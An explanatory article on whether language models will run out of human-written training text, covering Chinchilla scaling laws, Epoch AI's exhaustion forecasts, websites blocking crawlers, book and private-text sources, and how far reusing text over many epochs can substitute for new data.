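# Synthetic data, model collapse and the limit on human-written training text

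## Why would a shortage of text limit language models?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it from the public web, and they have improved such models largely by increasing the size of the model, the computation used to train it and the amount of text together. They can buy more chips to keep increasing the model size and computation for some time, but more text is harder to get. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That would only be of the same order as the text already in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The revised paper forecasts that training runs will use the whole stock of public human text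 between 2026 and 2032.

Models can produce text much faster than people, and text they generate for use in training is called synthetic data. Researchers disagree about whether it can replace human writing. Some experiments have ended in model collapse, in which models can get worse when they learn from the output of other models. How much this disagreement matters depends on how much a model gains from more text and what happens when the amount of text stops growing.

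### Tokens, pre-training and loss

A model reads and predicts text in units called tokens. The usual way of making them, byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the list of symbols reaches a chosen length. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The tokenizer of Llama 3, a model family from Meta, has 128,000 symbols. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) report in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* that it produces one token for about every 4.57 bytes of English. An English token is about 0.8 words.

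Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This happens trillions of times. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what this simple process produces.

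The loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. If p is typically one in seven, the loss is ln 7, or about 1.95. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 7, which means that predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 7 equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity is better.

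Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Figures from Kaplan, reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), show how much this omits. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on loss therefore limits what pre-training can deliver, but only indirectly limits what the finished system can do.

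### The scaling law

The most widely used account of how loss depends on model size and data comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because many sentences could continue in several ways. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the added loss from training on a limited sample of text, and it shrinks with more tokens. The constants A, B, E, α and β come from the fit, and the paper does not derive them from theory.

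Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). With C fixed, doubling the model's size means halving the text. The loss is lowest somewhere between a huge model trained on little text and a tiny model trained on a great deal, and training at that point is called compute-optimal. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which means that a small proportional increase in model size would help as much as the same increase in data. Since α and β turn out nearly equal, the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of C, and their ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter.

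This was new in 2022, because the large models of the day had followed a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. They had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own rule by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same amount of computation as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On a test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Developers had seemed to be competing mainly to build bigger models, but after this result they competed to a large extent for more text.

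Suppose a developer has 10^24 FLOP to train a model. With D = 20N, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², which gives N ≈ 91 billion parameters and D ≈ 1.8 trillion tokens. With 100 times the computation, both figures rise tenfold, to about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Another hundredfold increase in computation raises the amount of training text needed to about 180 trillion tokens.

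Two later studies support the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, although both found problems in the original paper. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, re-fitted the formula, and got different constants. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the way Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla itself. They were wrong because an optimisation routine had stopped too early. The re-fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, and brings the ratio back to about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) then found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up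 to 15.2%, but that the ratio hardly changes whichever count one uses.

So the rule has held up when its original data were re-examined, but it is less universal than it sounds. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models with adjustable token lengths and found that the ratio that stays steady is bytes of text per parameter, so a model needs fewer tokens per parameter when each token holds more text. The best ratio may also change with scale. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted a more flexible law to two sets of runs, and the best ratio fell as computation grew in one set and rose in the other. "Ten times the data for a hundred times the computation" is therefore only a good approximation.

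Many developers deliberately use far more text than the rule prescribes. Compute-optimal training minimises only the computation used in training, but a popular model answers queries for months or years, and a smaller model needs less computation for each one. Giving a model more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal is called overtraining. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists 2 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 2 7B, or about 290 per parameter, and 6 trillion for Google's Gemma 7B, or about 860 per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained at almost 100 times the compute-optimal ratio, and the 70-billion version at 10 times. For a given amount of computation, raising the ratio fivefold takes about 2.2 times as much text (the square root of five), which brings the shortage forward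 by a year in their forecast.

### The floor that fixed data sets

Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, and cannot get more. By the rule of 20, that is enough text for a model with 750 billion parameters, which would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the developer goes through the text only once, any further computation can only go into a larger model. As N grows, A/N^α shrinks towards zero but B/D^β does not change, so the loss approaches E + B/D^β and cannot fall below it.

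The table shows this floor for 15 trillion and 300 trillion tokens. The larger number is of the same order of magnitude as Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the usable stock of public human text.

| Text available, one pass | Floor with the 2024 re-fit | Floor with the 2022 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 1.849 | 1.766 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 1.828 | 1.724 |
| Unlimited (E alone) | 1.817 | 1.693 |

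With the re-fitted constants, twenty times as much text lowers the floor by 0.021. All the differences at this end of the scale are small, and 0.021 is about a quarter of the reduction from a hundredfold increase in computation. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP with unlimited text lowers the loss from 1.960 to 1.880. The twentyfold increase in text also cuts the part of the loss caused by scarce data by two thirds, from 0.032 to 0.011.

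These figures are less certain than their three decimals suggest. In the table, switching from one published set of constants to the other moves the floor by 0.08 to 0.10, several times more than the twentyfold increase in text does. Even within the re-fit, the standard error of E is 0.03. Subtracting one floor from the other cancels E, but the difference still depends on B and β, and the standard error of B is more than half of B. The largest of the original runs used about 500 billion tokens, so the floor for 300 trillion is an extrapolation to 600 times as much data and an infinitely large model.

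There is a deeper worry about the formula. Because it simply adds a term for size and a term for data, it assumes that the value of more text does not depend on how large the model is. Videau and colleagues measured the interaction directly and found that it is not zero, and that the additive law errs most where model size and data are most out of proportion, which is exactly where one has to look for a floor. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

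L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Under the coupled law, loss still has a floor of (B/D^β)^k + E as N grows without limit, but the floor's height is uncertain. On the paper's own runs, the estimate of E drops from 1.75 under the additive law to 1.14 under the coupled one. The paper warns that no run came near the point where loss stops falling, so the data cannot separate a constant floor from a term that is still slowly shrinking. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the coupling is weak and the two laws fit about equally well. This gives the table only slight support, since those measurements also stop far short of that point.

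The formula also doesn't cover text that a model sees more than once, because all the runs used to derive it lasted less than one epoch, a full pass over the corpus. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on a fixed text and found that the penalty for having less text grows with the size of the model, whereas in the additive law it is constant. Their models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million distinct training tokens. If the pattern holds for larger models, a shortage would hurt the largest ones most.

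The qualitative claim is therefore better supported than any number attached to it. Under each of these laws, a fixed amount of text limits what a larger model can achieve by pre-training, but none of the fits can establish where that limit lies or which abilities it would put out of reach.

### What models could add

In the scaling law, D is the number of training tokens, regardless of who or what wrote them. If a model's output worked as well as human writing, a developer could turn computation into data and reduce B/D^β as far as the budget allowed. Models can generate enough text for this. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. The difficulty is how useful those words are for training, which depends on how they are produced.

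The simplest method is free generation, in which a developer gives a model a topic and has it write a text such as a textbook chapter. Tramel, a researcher at the chip maker NVIDIA, traces this approach to Microsoft's Phi-1 in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026). Phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters, learned from about 7 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks, and solved half the problems in a standard programming test. Everything in such a text comes from the generating model and the prompt. Someone also has to choose the topics, and Tramel doubts that the approach can reach trillions of tokens, because the list of things a model should know is endless.

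In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing human document in another style or format. In Tramel's example, a sentence about California's electricity in 2019 changes from "nearly one-fifth" from solar to "close to 20%", while the state, year and quantity stay the same. The model adds another way of stating the human author's facts.

To produce checked solutions, a model attempts a problem and the developer keeps only the attempts that pass a verifier. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects attempts by a standard outside the model, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a person. Tramel describes a model translating a short Python function into C++, where running the result shows whether the translation works. The verifier adds information from outside the model because it can reject errors the model would have left in. Most prose has no such test, and Villalobos and colleagues leave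 open whether success in mathematics and programming will carry over to ordinary language.

Some people predict that synthetic data will remove the limit, because developers can generate more text as human text runs short, and loss will keep falling. Tramel even states that "synthetic pretraining is the way frontier models are built". Others predict that synthetic data will degrade the models trained on it. A model reproduces human text imperfectly and tends to miss what is rare, so a model trained on its output learns a narrower range of language and produces an even narrower range for the next model to learn from.

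Recursive training tests the two predictions. A researcher trains a model on human text, trains a second model on text generated by the first, and repeats the process for further generations, measuring each model's loss on human text that none of them has seen. A single round might not be enough, because a small defect in the generated text could be lost in measurement noise, but the defect can compound over repeated rounds. The tenth model should be about as good as the first if generated text is a full substitute for human text, and visibly worse if each generation loses a little. A worse tenth model would refute the strongest version of the optimistic prediction, that a token is worth the same whoever wrote it. It would not rule out every use of synthetic data, since a developer can keep the human text in the mix, rephrase it, or check what the model writes.

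## How much human text is there, and when was it forecast to run out?

The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos and colleagues estimate how much usable public text exists, project how much the largest training run will use each year, and look for the year when that run would need the whole stock. Many people call that point the data wall. The steps are simple enough to redo by hand, so readers can see which assumptions matter most.

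### The stock of public text

Nobody can count the pages of the web directly, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number from Google search results. They measured how often words occur in RefinedWeb, a large set of cleaned web pages, picked 100 words ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word occurs on one RefinedWeb page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words vary widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's ordinary search page reports only about half as many results as the programming interface the researchers used, so the median also depends on which count is right.

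An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central figures gives about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues use ranges instead of single figures and report a median of 510 trillion, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The same calculation for Common Crawl, which has 75 billion distinct addresses, gives 130 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimate 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including what search engines do not index.

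Villalobos and colleagues adjust this raw amount for quality and repetition to estimate how much text developers could use. Much of the web is duplicates, spam or boilerplate, and they judge that 10 to 40% of the deduplicated text is good enough for training. Developers can also train on the same text for several epochs, which increases its effective size up to fivefold compared with a single pass. With both adjustments, they estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. For example, if 20% of the raw 510 trillion tokens are usable and are reused threefold, the effective stock is 510 × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct text, and the rest is repetition.

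### The demand for text

Villalobos and colleagues project demand in two ways. One extrapolates from the past growth of the datasets used to train notable language models, which was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.4. The stock of 300 trillion tokens is 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3, released in April 2024. At that growth rate, datasets would become 20 times larger in 3.4 years and match the stock in the autumn of 2027.

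The other projection starts from computation. Combining C = 6ND with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives

D = √(20C/6)

Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for which this formula gives 13 trillion tokens. For 5 × 10^28 FLOP, it gives about 410 trillion tokens, which is roughly where the paper's lines for demand and stock cross. The difference from the paper's headline stock of 300 trillion hardly matters, because demand growing 2.4-fold a year would rise from 300 trillion to 410 trillion in about four months.

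Reaching 5 × 10^28 FLOP takes a thousandfold increase in computation over Gemini Ultra, which Google announced at the end of 2023. Epoch AI has measured growth of four to five times a year, so the increase should take 4.3 to 5 years, which again leads to 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues weight the two projections equally in their final forecast, which has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The projections agree closely until about 2030, after which the one based on computation slows because of limits on electricity, chips and money.

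Developers who overtrain fivefold use up the same stock of text with a fifth of the computation. Since computation grows four- to fivefold a year, they would run out about a year earlier, in 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 uses up the stock with a hundredth of the computation, which would move the date about three years earlier, to 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues take the factor of five from a small economic model, in which a developer splits a fixed amount of computation between training a language model and answering queries. The developer chooses the model size, dataset and price to maximize profit. Demand for answers rises with a power r of the language model's quality and falls with a power h of the price. When r is 7 and h is 1.1, the most profitable language model is close to compute-optimal. Raising h to 2 makes fivefold overtraining most profitable, and with r at 10 and h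 at 2.4 the factor reaches about 100 at the scale of GPT-4. Villalobos and colleagues tried these values without estimating them from sales, so the economic model makes heavy overtraining plausible but is a poor guide to how much to expect.

Running out of new human text would not stop progress immediately, because larger models trained on the same text would still improve until their loss neared its floor. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, enlarging models could improve them as much as a further hundredfold of compute-optimal scaling, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more computation. They expect this to keep progress going, at a slowing pace, for three to six years.

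### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The first version of the forecast gave a much earlier date. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) divided text into high and low quality. High-quality text had passed a filter, such as an editor, a peer reviewer or readers' votes. To measure it, they added up the words in digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code, and assumed that these make up 30 to 50% of a good training set. This gave a total of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. Their two median projections for when this stock would run out were early and mid 2024, and both 90% intervals ended before 2026. For low-quality text, the medians were 2032 and 2040.

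In April 2024, about when the 2022 forecast had expected, a model's training data exceeded the estimated stock of high-quality text. The model was Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The expected shortage didn't follow, because developers no longer needed to restrict themselves to that kind of text. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues found that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful than curated collections, could work better for training. Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of good text fivefold as a result. Muennighoff and colleagues also found in 2023 that models can train on the same text several times without much harm, which increased the effective supply by a further factor of two to five.

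Together these changes raised the estimate from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, although the two factors multiply to between 10 and 25 and so do not quite explain a thirtyfold increase. Demand that grows 2.4 times a year takes 3.9 years to grow thirtyfold, which is almost exactly the shift from 2024 to 2028. The date would have moved further if demand had not also sped up. In the 2022 version, datasets doubled every 16 months, and at that rate the extra text would have delayed the date by about six and a half years.

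The later date should be treated with caution because of this history. The estimate rose thirtyfold between the two versions because researchers changed their minds about which text was worth using and how often, not because the web grew that much. They could change their minds again, moving the date in either direction. Epoch AI's staff never treated the forecast that text would run out as a prediction that AI would stall. Some team members, polled in 2022, put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040 at about 20%.

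### How much the assumptions matter

Because demand grows exponentially, large errors in the estimated stock cause only small errors in the forecast date. If the true stock is k times the estimate, the date moves by log₁₀(k)/0.38 years. The table applies this formula to several possible errors.

| Changed assumption | Stock multiplied by | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion indexed pages, not 250 billion | 0.4 | 13 months earlier |
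| 1.2 trillion indexed pages | 4.8 | 21 months later |
| 10% of the text is usable, not 20% | 0.5 | 10 months earlier |
| 40% of the text is usable | 2 | 10 months later |
| English makes up 20% of the web, not 45% | 2.25 | 11 months later |
| The web grows 10% a year for four years, not 0% | 1.46 | 5 months later |
| The developer has only Common Crawl | 0.25 | 19 months earlier |

The quality cut is the most debatable of these inputs, because quality has no natural threshold. The range of 10 to 40% is at least consistent with practice. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) notes that FineWeb, a widely used public training set, discarded about 85% of its tokens, and so kept about 15%. A better filter might find useful documents among those FineWeb discarded, while a developer who wants only excellent text would keep less. Only a very large change in the cut would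 move the date by more than two years.

The web's growth rate matters less than the growth in demand for training text, because even a web that grew by 10% a year would fall far behind demand that grows by 140%. Villalobos and colleagues found that the size of Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average for about a decade, while the number of internet users grew by 1.8% a year and Wikipedia by 2.6%. It is unclear why the index has not grown too. Dead links may cancel out new pages, since most studies find that between 2 and 16% of links break each year. Google may also hold its index at a fixed size to save money, or the method may miss pages outside the West, where most new users live.

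The assumption that a single training run can use all of the text seems the weakest, because no company except perhaps Google is known to hold a complete copy of Google's index. The 2022 version of the paper was more careful on this point. It estimated that one well-funded company could probably get about 100 trillion words, and that all the large technology companies together could get ten times that. With the same filtering and reuse, a developer who relied on Common Crawl alone would have an effective stock of about 80 trillion tokens, which demand would reach in early 2026 if it followed the historical trend.

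Demand for text could also turn out lower than projected. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.8. An unknown share of that gain comes from learning more from each token, and they think it could be enough to make up for the shortage of text.

### Websites that close their doors

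The forecast counts text that anyone can read, and website owners have begun to object to AI training on it. They usually do this with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers (programs that copy web pages) which parts of a site each may visit, though compliance is voluntary.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, traced these files back to 2016 for about 14,000 websites behind three public training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if it blocked the crawler of at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl. The restricted share of all tokens rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7% by April 2024. Among the sites that supply the most text, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% within a year. News sites led the change. Terms of service restrict even more text. About 45% of the tokens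 in C4 come from sites whose terms restrict crawling, although most crawlers ignore them.

These totals overstate what any one developer loses, because a site counts as closed even if it blocks only one of the seven. Among the largest sources in C4, site owners restricted OpenAI's crawlers on 25.9% of tokens, Google's AI crawler on 9.8% and Meta's on 4.1%. They had often listed only the best-known company.

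Recent counts of how many sites block crawlers depend heavily on which sites are included. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites blocked Common Crawl's crawler in September 2025, and 10.6% blocked OpenAI's. Among the thousand most visited, 25.2% blocked OpenAI's. In 2026, 41.3% of the sites tracked in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, blocked Common Crawl. Search Engine Journal reports that 75% of leading American and British news sites block it. Growth in blocking may have slowed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a study of popular sites in which new restrictions surged at first and then rose more gradually.

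All this has little effect on the date of exhaustion. Losing 7% of the stock brings it forward by one month, and losing 45% by eight months. Many of the closed pages are also still available in old copies. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a set of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl and found about 353,000 robots.txt files that name Common Crawl's crawler, probably because the owners objected after their pages had been archived. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a model rated as educational, come from sites that now block Common Crawl from those pages.

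The effect on quality is potentially more serious, because reliable news sites are more likely to block crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that 55.4% of news outlets with a high rating for factual accuracy blocked OpenAI's crawler, against 3.7% of those with a low rating. New text collected by a crawler that respects these blocks should therefore include less journalism from accurate outlets. Yet they also scored samples of FineWeb for educational value, and found that the share of tokens that passed the threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. The two results can both be true, because educational value is different from accuracy.

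### Licences and bought books

A closed site may still sell access. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* describes technology companies paying skilled writers and experts to produce new text. Such deals add little to the total amount of text, but they change who can use it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of other companies. If this becomes more common, it will make less sense to treat human text as a single stock that every developer shares.

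Developers can also buy books. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled in a copyright case that several authors had brought against Anthropic. According to the ruling, the company bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup held that both this scanning and training on the books were fair use, an exception in American copyright law. He did not excuse the millions of pirated copies that Anthropic had also collected, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. By his reasoning, a developer that buys a printed book can scan it and train on it without a further licence, though other courts may disagree.

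Books are good text, but there are too few of them to change the forecast much. In a sample that Villalobos and colleagues examined, the average book had about 587,000 characters, or roughly 140,000 tokens. Google counted about 130 million distinct titles in the world in 2010. Scanning all of them would yield around 18 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3. Adding these to 100 trillion tokens of usable web text would postpone the date when text is forecast to run out by about two months.

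### Private posts and messages

Much more text is behind logins. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Facebook's users have written about 100 trillion tokens in ten years. Facebook accounts for 3.6% of web traffic, so if text is proportional to traffic, all platforms together should hold about 3,000 trillion. The same calculation gives 1,370 trillion starting from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit, which is public and serves as a check. They take the geometric mean, 760 trillion. The four estimates differ by a factor of 20, so this figure is little more than a guess at the order of magnitude.

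The paper estimates that messages produce 165 trillion tokens a year, based on the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020 and an average of 5.66 words each. This is too low, because the paper multiplies by its conversion rate of 0.8 words per token when it should divide. The average message is about 7 tokens, not 4.5, which brings the total to about 260 trillion a year. Email might add 625 trillion tokens a year, if a tenth of all emails are unique and contain 50 words each.

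They estimate that private text could raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens and delay a shortage by about a year and a half. The correction for messages would add a few months at most. The delay would probably be shorter, because chat is repetitive and much of it would teach a model little. Using it would also violate the privacy of people who never expected a company to train on their conversations. The text is also scattered among rival companies, some of which cannot read it. WhatsApp, for example, encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can see them.

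### Other forecasts

The worry slightly predates Epoch AI's paper. A few months after DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law in 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in an essay called *chinchilla's wild implications* that lack of data would soon limit models more than their size. According to Villalobos and colleagues, nostalgebraist found only enough high-quality text for a compute-optimal model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, or about 110 billion parameters and 2.2 trillion tokens. The essay was right that data was becoming a constraint, but its estimate of the stock was far too low, for much the same reason as Epoch AI's first forecast. Meta used nearly seven times as much text two years later.

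*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* addresses the broader question of which of several shortages will limit scaling first. Its data estimate includes images and video as well as text. It assumes that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and it counts each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in every input, the estimate is 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This result depends heavily on the rate used to convert images and video into tokens, and according to the study itself, nobody has established whether a model learns language from video at anything like that rate.

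It projects that electricity and chip supplies will allow training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. A compute-optimal run of that size would need about 820 trillion tokens, two to three times the effective stock of text. On these numbers, text runs short before 2030, but a moderate contribution from other sources could cover the shortfall.

The next restatement, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, appeared in September 2025. It keeps the stock at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and raises the growth of datasets to 2.7 times a year. In one place it calls exhaustion plausible before 2027, and in another it says that training runs could use all public human text before 2030, especially with overtraining. Both statements fit these figures, since growth at that rate from Llama 3 would reach 100 trillion tokens in early 2026, 300 trillion in spring 2027 and 1,000 trillion in summer 2028. According to Data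 Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*, the AI Index Report 2026 still mentions the original projections of 2026 to 2032.

*AI in 2030* also gives a reason why the trend in demand might not continue. Developers have been moving computation from pre-training to reasoning training, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. By one estimate, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to train its R1 model this way, and the model generated trillions of tokens while attempting them. If more computation moves to reasoning training, the largest runs will need less new human text than either of the 2024 projections assumed, and the stock will last longer even if no new sources of text are found.

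## How far can the same text be reused?

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again before generating more with a model. Repetition requires only computation, so it is the baseline for judging synthetic data. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already assumes about three passes over the distinct text. If thirty passes worked as well as three, the forecast date would be 2.6 years later.

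### Diminishing returns

The standard account comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who in 2023 trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, with varying amounts of repetition. For the same computation, up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as text that was all new. To describe longer runs, they kept the Chinchilla scaling law but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the effective data D′:

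D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four epochs means R = 3. The formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) shows that if this fraction is δ, the values of the passes form a geometric series and R* equals (1 − δ)/δ. Muennighoff and colleagues' fit put R* at about 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the last. After 15 repeats, another pass is worth a little over a third as much as new text. D′ stays below U(1 + R*), or 16.4 times the distinct text, no matter how many passes follow.

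The fitted value of R* varies with the runs used to fit it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to its own runs and got 7.75. Re-fitting it to the 2023 runs, including some of up to 64 epochs, gave 23.8. The table shows effective data as a multiple of the distinct text for all three values.

| Epochs | R* = 7.75 | R* = 15.4 | R* = 23.8 |
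|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 8.7 | 15.2 | 20.2 |
| Unlimited | 8.8 | 16.4 | 24.8 |

For up to four epochs, the choice of R* hardly matters, and alternatives are least likely to do better than repetition. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained each model with 10^18 FLOP and 100 million tokens of web text. Some runs used the first 1, 5 or 10% of the computation to train on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets or the successive states of cellular automata (grids of cells that change by a fixed rule). All of these runs had a higher loss on web text than training on web text alone.

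That experiment tested artificial patterns, which are very different from prose written by a model. The comparison also favored repetition, because the compute budget allowed only two or three passes over the data (by C ≈ 6ND, for models with 561 to 708 million parameters).

### When another pass does harm

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that an extra epoch can harm a model, whereas in the 2023 formula it can be nearly worthless but never harmful. They asked how good a model can get if the text is fixed and computation is unlimited, using only 200 million tokens of web text. Their models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, while a compute-optimal model for that much text would have 10 million.

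With 300 million parameters, loss on unseen text fell for several epochs and then rose. Making the model larger also helped only up to a point. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. These are signs of overfitting, in which a model memorises quirks of its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to other text. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen overfitting but removed most of the affected runs before fitting their formula, as Kim and colleagues point out.

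*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a model with 150 million parameters trained on 75 million tokens. The model's loss was lowest at epoch 16, then rose steadily until training ended at epoch 100.

The main remedy is an old one. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their two largest models was 3.2, about thirty times higher. With weight decay tuned, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

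L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. Doubling the model's size halves what remains above 3.43, which is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model. Without the stronger weight decay, the best loss was 3.75.

They got further by ensembling, or training several models on the same text with different starting parameters and document orders, then averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a passage holds several overlapping clues to what comes next, and separately trained models pick up different ones. Models in a good ensemble can also overfit more than a model used alone, and they did best with about twice the epochs and half the weight decay. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports a related effect: averaging models slows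 the late rise in loss and delays the best point to stop training.

Kim and colleagues measure these gains by how much text ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. Their best single model matched ordinary training on 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five such models matched 3.75 times as much. They extrapolate that these figures would rise to 2.29 for a single infinitely large model and 5.17 for an ensemble of infinitely many such models. The gains were about the same when they repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

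An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one, but a developer can recover most of the gain in a single model. Kim and colleagues had eight models generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even when the generated text came from a single model of the same size, a new model trained on the same kind of mixture outperformed the one that generated the text. So a developer doesn't have to choose between synthetic data and repetition, at least when the human text stays in the mixture.

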